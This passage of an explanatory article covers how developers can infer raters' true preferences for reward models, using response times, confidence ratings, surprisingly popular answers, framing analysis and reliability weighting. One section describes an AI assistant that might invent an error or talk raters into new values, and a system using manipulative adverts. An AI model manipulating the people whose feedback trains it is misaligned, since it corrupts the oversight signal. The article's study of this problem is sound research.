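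Real data don't always meet the condition. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that the condition was conclusive for slightly more than 60% of the choices in one earlier experiment. The paper also shows how to adjust the condition if people select one option faster than the other, and suggests dividing each person's response times by the time they take to answer a simple question.

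### Undoing a known bias

Benkert and colleagues also show that response times can correct for some systematic biases. The method needs two versions of a question that bias people in opposite directions, and the two biases must be equally strong for an indifferent person.

Suppose raters lean towards whichever answer comes first, so that 80% choose A when A comes first and 50% choose A when B comes first. An indifferent rater would choose the first answer in either case and take the same time. Raters who really prefer one answer choose it faster than that when it comes first. So the share of raters who choose A within the indifferent rater's response time when A comes first, and the share who choose B within that time when B comes first, must add up to 100%.

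If 70% of the raters who see A first have chosen A within six seconds, and 30% of those who see B first have chosen B, then 70% of raters really prefer A. Averaging the two orders would have given 65%. Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment that included a neutral version of the question, and its prediction was very close to what people chose in the neutral version. The method can't help with a bias that the developer doesn't know about or can't reverse, such as a misconception.

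### Response times from many raters

Response times can also help when raters have different values. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous choices alone can't reliably show which answer has the higher average reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding response times solves this problem, even if each person makes only one choice. The method estimates the boundary a from the fastest responses, then uses it to estimate each person's reward gap from their choice and response time. Each estimate is noisy, but with the right boundary their average approaches the true average reward gap.

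This method requires everyone to share the same boundary. If people differ in caution, the estimated boundary approaches that of the least cautious person. In the simpler formula above, using a boundary of 0.5 for someone whose boundary is 1 would halve their inferred gap. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate boundaries for different tasks, interfaces or groups of people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt to new types of rater, sets every boundary to 0.5, which is the same as assuming β = 1 for everyone.

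Another complication is that recorded times include reading time. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone. Without this correction, their estimate of the boundary would grow without limit as the dataset grew. Delays that vary between people or questions, such as the extra time needed to read longer answers, are harder to handle. Sawarni and colleagues designed their training method so that small errors in the assumed delay have little effect.

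On real choices, the benefit has been small. Echenique and colleagues used data from 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They measured how closely each method's estimate matched the average of the participants' individual preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, their method scored about 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.994. They estimated the individual preferences by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, so the test couldn't show whether either method recovered the true rewards.

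Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on text. Their method, ResponseRank, assumes only that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect larger gaps in reward between the options than the same rater's slower ones, and trains the reward model to rank the gaps in that order. With simulated response times, it matched plain Bradley-Terry using 61–83% of the data.

The response-time method performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it, which may have hidden any link between speed and preference. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that response times improve reward models in a simpler labelling task of this kind.

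Agreement among raters was a better signal. When ResponseRank used agreement among the four labels on each pair as its measure of strength, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. But raters can agree on a mistake, so this signal would also make the model more certain of errors that most raters make.

### What stated confidence adds

A developer can also ask raters how sure they are. Suppose a rater reports a 73% chance of being right about a pair, and is right on 73% of such pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of β × gap is then 1. The analyst has learned this product from one answer instead of many repeated choices, but still can't separate β from the gap.

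Asking raters how much better one answer is comes closer to measuring the gap between the answers, but one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compared strength ratings only within each rater's own labels. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the ratings were noisy and that there were too few useful contrasts between "slight" and "clear" preferences.

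Statements like these contain some information about random error. In the repeat judgements described earlier, people stuck to their choice more often after calling an answer "much" better than after calling it "slightly" better. But people can also be certain of a false belief. A developer can check for this by comparing stated confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers, but this again helps only if the result carries over to other questions.

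### Predictions of other raters' answers

Extra votes and confidence ratings don't help much when most raters confidently make the same mistake. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person which answer is right and what share of people will choose each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

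One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to expect many others to get it wrong, so they predict many yes votes. People who say yes also expect most others to agree with them. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, so the method selects it.

The same could happen when raters compare a polished answer with a plain one. Suppose half of the polished answers contain a serious error, which makes the plain answer better. When there is an error, 35% of raters notice it, and when there isn't, 10% wrongly think they have found one. All the raters know these figures, and in this case the polished answer does contain an error.

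| Rater | Share of raters | Choice | Rater's probability that the polished answer is sound | Predicted share choosing the polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices no error | 65% | Polished | 58% | 80% |
| Notices an error | 35% | Plain | 22% | 71% |

The average prediction is that 76% of raters will choose the polished answer, but only 65% do. The plain answer gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 24%, so the method correctly selects it even though most raters chose the polished one.

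This works because the raters agree on what would happen in each case. If the polished answer were sound, 90% would choose it, and if it were flawed, 65% would. A rater who is unsure which case applies predicts something between 65% and 90%. The true share is at one end of that range, so whichever answer is right gets a larger share of the votes than raters predict on average.

The method therefore requires raters to have an accurate, shared idea of how often people make the mistake. Suppose the raters who notice the error think it is obvious and predict that only 50% will choose the polished answer, while the others predict 60%. The average prediction is about 57%, but 65% actually choose the polished answer, so the method selects it despite the error. The method also fails if nobody notices the error, or if everybody misreads the instructions and marks the worse answer.

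Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. But if the choice between two chatbot answers is a matter of taste, a surprisingly popular answer may only show that people underestimate how common a minority preference is.

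## Assumptions about raters that choices cannot supply

A surprisingly popular answer points to a common mistake only if the question has a right answer, and someone has to judge whether it does before counting the votes. Judgments like this are normative assumptions. We use them to decide between explanations that predict the same data, so more choices of the same kind can't test them. We can still test each assumption on a rater whose values and mistakes we already know, and see where it leads to the wrong conclusion.

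### Nearly rational people

The most common assumption is that people mostly do what serves their values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. But an analyst who allows only for random errors can't rule out that the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An analyst who assumes the wrong bias, such as caring too much about the present, might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

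Shah and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn a person's planner from data, without a list of biases. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still leaves the explanation in which the person has the opposite reward and always picks the worst action, so each of their two methods needs a further assumption:

1. The analyst knows the reward in some tasks. The network first learns to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. The analyst then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that make it reproduce the behaviour in the other tasks.
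2. The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner, and the analyst finds the rewards that fit best under it. Training then adjusts the network and the rewards to match what the person does.

The tests of both methods used 12 kinds of simulated people in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also chose noisily. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system earned when it planned with the inferred rewards. The ranges cover two training schedules.

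| Method | Average over all 12 | Perfect planner, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% | 87% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 85–86% | 86–89% |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | −4% to 3% | −4% to 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 72% | 98% |

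On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network, which lowered performance by about 11 percentage points when the person planned perfectly. Learning compares better when noisy people are included. The exact planner earned only 9% with someone who was noisy but otherwise optimal, and it averaged less than both learning methods. An exact planner that allowed for noise would presumably have done better.

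Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were useless. One of those versions still predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 64% for the same training with the start, so the network that predicted moves better was not the one that had learned more about the goal.

Later researchers mostly kept some explicit model of how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans part of the way, acts and then plans again, so a system can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. As described earlier, Chan and colleagues found that assuming a roughly correct bias often worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. Neural networks have improved since 2019, but a better network would still need something to determine the direction of the reward. *Trust,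 Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that, with feedback from several experts, reversing both the reward and the trust placed in every expert fits the feedback equally well and trains a system to do the opposite.

The assumption that raters are nearly rational is wrong for a rater who always picks the longer answer because they can't check the facts. A perfectly rational rater who preferred long answers would make the same choices, so those choices provide no evidence against rationality to a method that starts by assuming it.

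Analysts could detect this mistake if they knew the raters' rewards, but they need a way to learn them. Chan and colleagues note that experimenters who ask people what their rewards are would not notice a bias in the reports. Experimenters can instead assign a reward, for example by telling raters to pick the more accurate answer. The analyst must then assume that raters plan in the same way when they follow their own values, but Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

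### People who choose consistently

A weaker assumption covers only some people's choices. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (working paper 2018, journal article 2020), Goldin and Reck study choices that depend on a frame, a feature of the situation that affects choices but has no bearing on what people want, such as which option is the default. They assume that anyone who would choose the same option under every frame prefers that option.

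The method works even if each person chooses only once. Suppose 40% of customers share their data with a company when they have to opt in, and 65% do when their data is shared unless they opt out. If making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, the 40% who opt in would also have shared under the other policy, and the 35% who opt out would have refused under either. The remaining 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to share.

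The same calculation works for the order in which two answers appear. In the earlier example, 80% of raters chose A when it came first and 50% did when it came second. So 50% choose A in either order, 20% choose B in either order, and 50/70, or 71%, of these consistent raters prefer A. If a few contrary raters choose whichever answer comes second, the method counts them as consistent raters, half preferring A and half preferring B. That pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the true share is at least 71%.

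The analyst must assign frames randomly, or as good as randomly, and decide what counts as a frame. Goldin and Reck mention someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, and nobody would call those choices inconsistent. For raters, the order of the answers is a frame, but an instruction to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness isn't, because it changes the question.

The method fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. In one of Goldin and Reck's examples, impatient people choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever is the default, though some of them would, by their own standards, be better off waiting. The rater who always picks the longer answer also passes the test, because changing the order of the answers doesn't change their choice.

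### From consistent people to everyone else

Consistent people may want different things from those who follow the frame. Goldin and Reck examine this with pension data from a large American firm that began enrolling new employees automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49% joined the plan, and afterwards 86% did. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, and 78% of those preferred to join. The answer for everyone depends on what we assume about the rest:

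| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The second row is doubtful because groups with more consistent employees were also keener to join. Matching people by pay, age, sex and race deals with part of this problem, but fails if something unrecorded, such as skill with money, affects both consistency and preference. The last row comes from a model in which people make the effort to choose only when the choice matters enough to them. All three specific assumptions imply a clear majority for joining, so that conclusion is much safer than any of the exact percentages.

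Some people may have no settled preference to recover. Goldin and Reck observe that anyone who believes this about inconsistent people can stop at the 78%. A developer who believes the same about inconsistent raters would have to accept a reward based only on the consistent ones.

### More time, better tools or expert help

Goldin and Reck also suggest making it easier or harder to choose well, for example by asking some people to remember a ten-digit number while they decide. In the example of customers and their data, suppose simpler privacy settings raised the percentage who choose consistently from 75% to 95%, but raised the percentage who consistently choose to share their data only from 40% to 45%. Then only a quarter of the newly consistent customers would want to share, and the majority among consistent customers would change from 53% in favour of sharing to 53% against.

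This calculation assumes that the simpler settings help people choose without changing what they want. Developers who treat raters' most careful judgements as their real values need the same assumption. Suppose a rater picks A over B 73% of the time with one minute per pair (log-odds of about 1) and 95% of the time with an hour (log-odds of about 3).

| Explanation | Gap (A minus B) | β with a minute | β with an hour |
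|---|---|---|---|
| Values A, and time helps | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Values A more strongly, but judges less well | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Values B, and time makes the errors worse | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Comes to value A more over the hour | 1, then 3 | 1 | 1 |

If values stay fixed, dividing 3 by 1 shows that β is three times as high with an hour. We learn only this ratio about competence, because the choices still don't determine the scale of the reward.

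To learn which answer the rater values more, we have to assume that the rater makes almost no errors in one of the conditions. If that is the one-hour condition, the rater values A more, but we still don't know by how much.

We also have to assume which condition leads to better judgement. If the rater picked A 27% of the time with a minute to decide and 95% with an hour, β would have opposite signs in the two conditions, and the choices wouldn't show which sign was right. Researchers usually trust the slower judgement. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), for instance, uses people under time pressure to simulate unreliable feedback. Trusting the slower judgement seems reasonable for finding a bug in a program, but less so for deciding which of two jokes is funnier.

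Help from an expert or an AI assistant raises a more serious objection, because it can persuade as well as inform. Suppose a rater prefers A, then switches to B after an assistant says that A contains an error. The second choice is better evidence of what the rater values if the error is real, but the first is better evidence if the assistant invented it. The assistant might also talk about caution until the rater cares more about it, and then it isn't obvious that either choice is a mistake.

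Armstrong and Mindermann try to distinguish informing people from overriding their preferences. Their example is a system that shows manipulative adverts and then infers that people love the products they buy. They define overriding someone's reward as putting them in a situation where their behaviour scores much worse by that reward than it could have. The definition matches most people's idea of manipulation, but we can apply it only if we already know the reward.

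Goldin and Reck describe a partial test. If a change in conditions only makes people less sensitive to a frame, it shouldn't alter their choices where no frame is affecting them. A developer could therefore give raters the assistant on questions they already understand fully and check whether their choices change. A harsher test would have the assistant argue for the wrong answer on pairs with known answers. If raters follow it, their assisted choices can't serve as the standard. Passing would be weaker evidence that those choices can, because raters who resist a false claim about arithmetic may still be swayed on a question of values.

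### Reliability one question at a time

Other researchers keep the ordinary conditions and model how reliable each label is. If β can take any value on any question, choices provide no information about the reward, so these methods must restrict how reliability varies. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback should match their true values, given what the rater knows and can judge. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, its preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

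Giving accuracy extra weight is an improvement if the raters cared about accuracy but couldn't check it. If they preferred a friendly answer with a small error, the extra weight replaces their values with the researchers'. The adjustment would look the same in both cases.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues let the chance that a label is reversed depend on the comparison. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct, weights the labels by those probabilities in training, then repeats both steps. It raised win rates by up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers.

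The Crowd-BT formula illustrates how such weights can discount a dissenting label. Suppose raters report their preference correctly 90% of the time. If the current reward model gives A a 90% chance of winning, a label for B has a 50% chance of being a correct report. If the model gives A a 99% chance, that falls to 8%. This discounting helps when the label for B is a misclick, but when the rater belongs to a minority that wants B, the method treats the minority's labels as probable errors because it fits only one reward.

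*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference, even on controversial or subjective topics, and estimates raters' reliability from their conflicting labels. A rater with unusual political views could therefore get a low reliability score for disagreeing with the majority, and their labels would count for less. The assumption that such topics have one true preference is normative, though it appears in the paper as part of a statistical model.

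### People's own judgements of error

Armstrong would take these assumptions from the ones people already make about each other. Suppose someone will pay either £1 or £3 for the same chocolate bar, depending on what happened just before. Nearly everyone would call the difference a bias if it came from seeing a random number on a spinning wheel, but a matter of taste if it came from learning whether the bar contained nuts. The pattern of choices is the same in both cases, so people are judging by a shared view of what should matter. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong is encouraged by how widely people agree about such cases.

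We could also assume that expressions of regret are sincere, so that the smoker who regrets every cigarette would count as making a mistake. But people say they are delighted with presents they dislike, and some people regret whatever they choose. We could add rules about when to believe someone, but with enough rules we would be writing the full theory of human error that the assumption was meant to avoid.

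Asking raters directly which of their choices were mistakes has similar limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A system that learned from these answers would also be influenced by how the questions were asked.

This is why a critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls people's methods for judging one another "just as unidentifiable" as their preferences. A rater's statement "that was a mistake" is also behaviour, and it could be accurate, biased or the opposite of what the rater believes.

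Besides proposing to look inside the brain, Armstrong gives two replies. The practical one is that learning one person's values tells us little about anyone else's, while learning how people interpret each other would help with everybody. The other is that the ways people interpret each other are part of what we mean by human values, so there is no separate fact that could make them wrong.

The second reply removes the ambiguity only by definition, so a mistake everybody shares, such as mistaking a long answer for a careful one, can count as a value. The critic also worries that a system built on people's mental models would inherit their errors, such as false ideas about engineering. Armstrong answers that these models are clearest in central cases, such as wanting to help someone who is drowning, and that a system could give them less weight in unusual cases. That would make the system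 more cautious, but it wouldn't help with a common error about an ordinary question.

### Why unlimited behaviour is not enough

More data can't replace these assumptions, even in Christiano's extreme case of a system with a complete table of human behaviour. The system could copy a person, but to do better than that person it would need a model of their mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair".

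Christiano doubts that describing human imperfections is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. People aren't rational agents with some noise added, and evolution didn't shape the brain to pursue what we now care about. If we asked what the brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to promote.

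In 2015, Christiano expected AI to become good at predicting people and matching experts without solving this problem, so progress on those abilities isn't evidence against the argument. Better cognitive science might help, but he thought it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

The argument allows for systems that don't try to determine what people want. One reader of the essay suggests that when a preference is unclear, a system should protect the person's ability to decide for themselves, even if that satisfies fewer preferences. This is also a normative assumption, and it is hard to make precise. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, merely failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their reward, and they acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.
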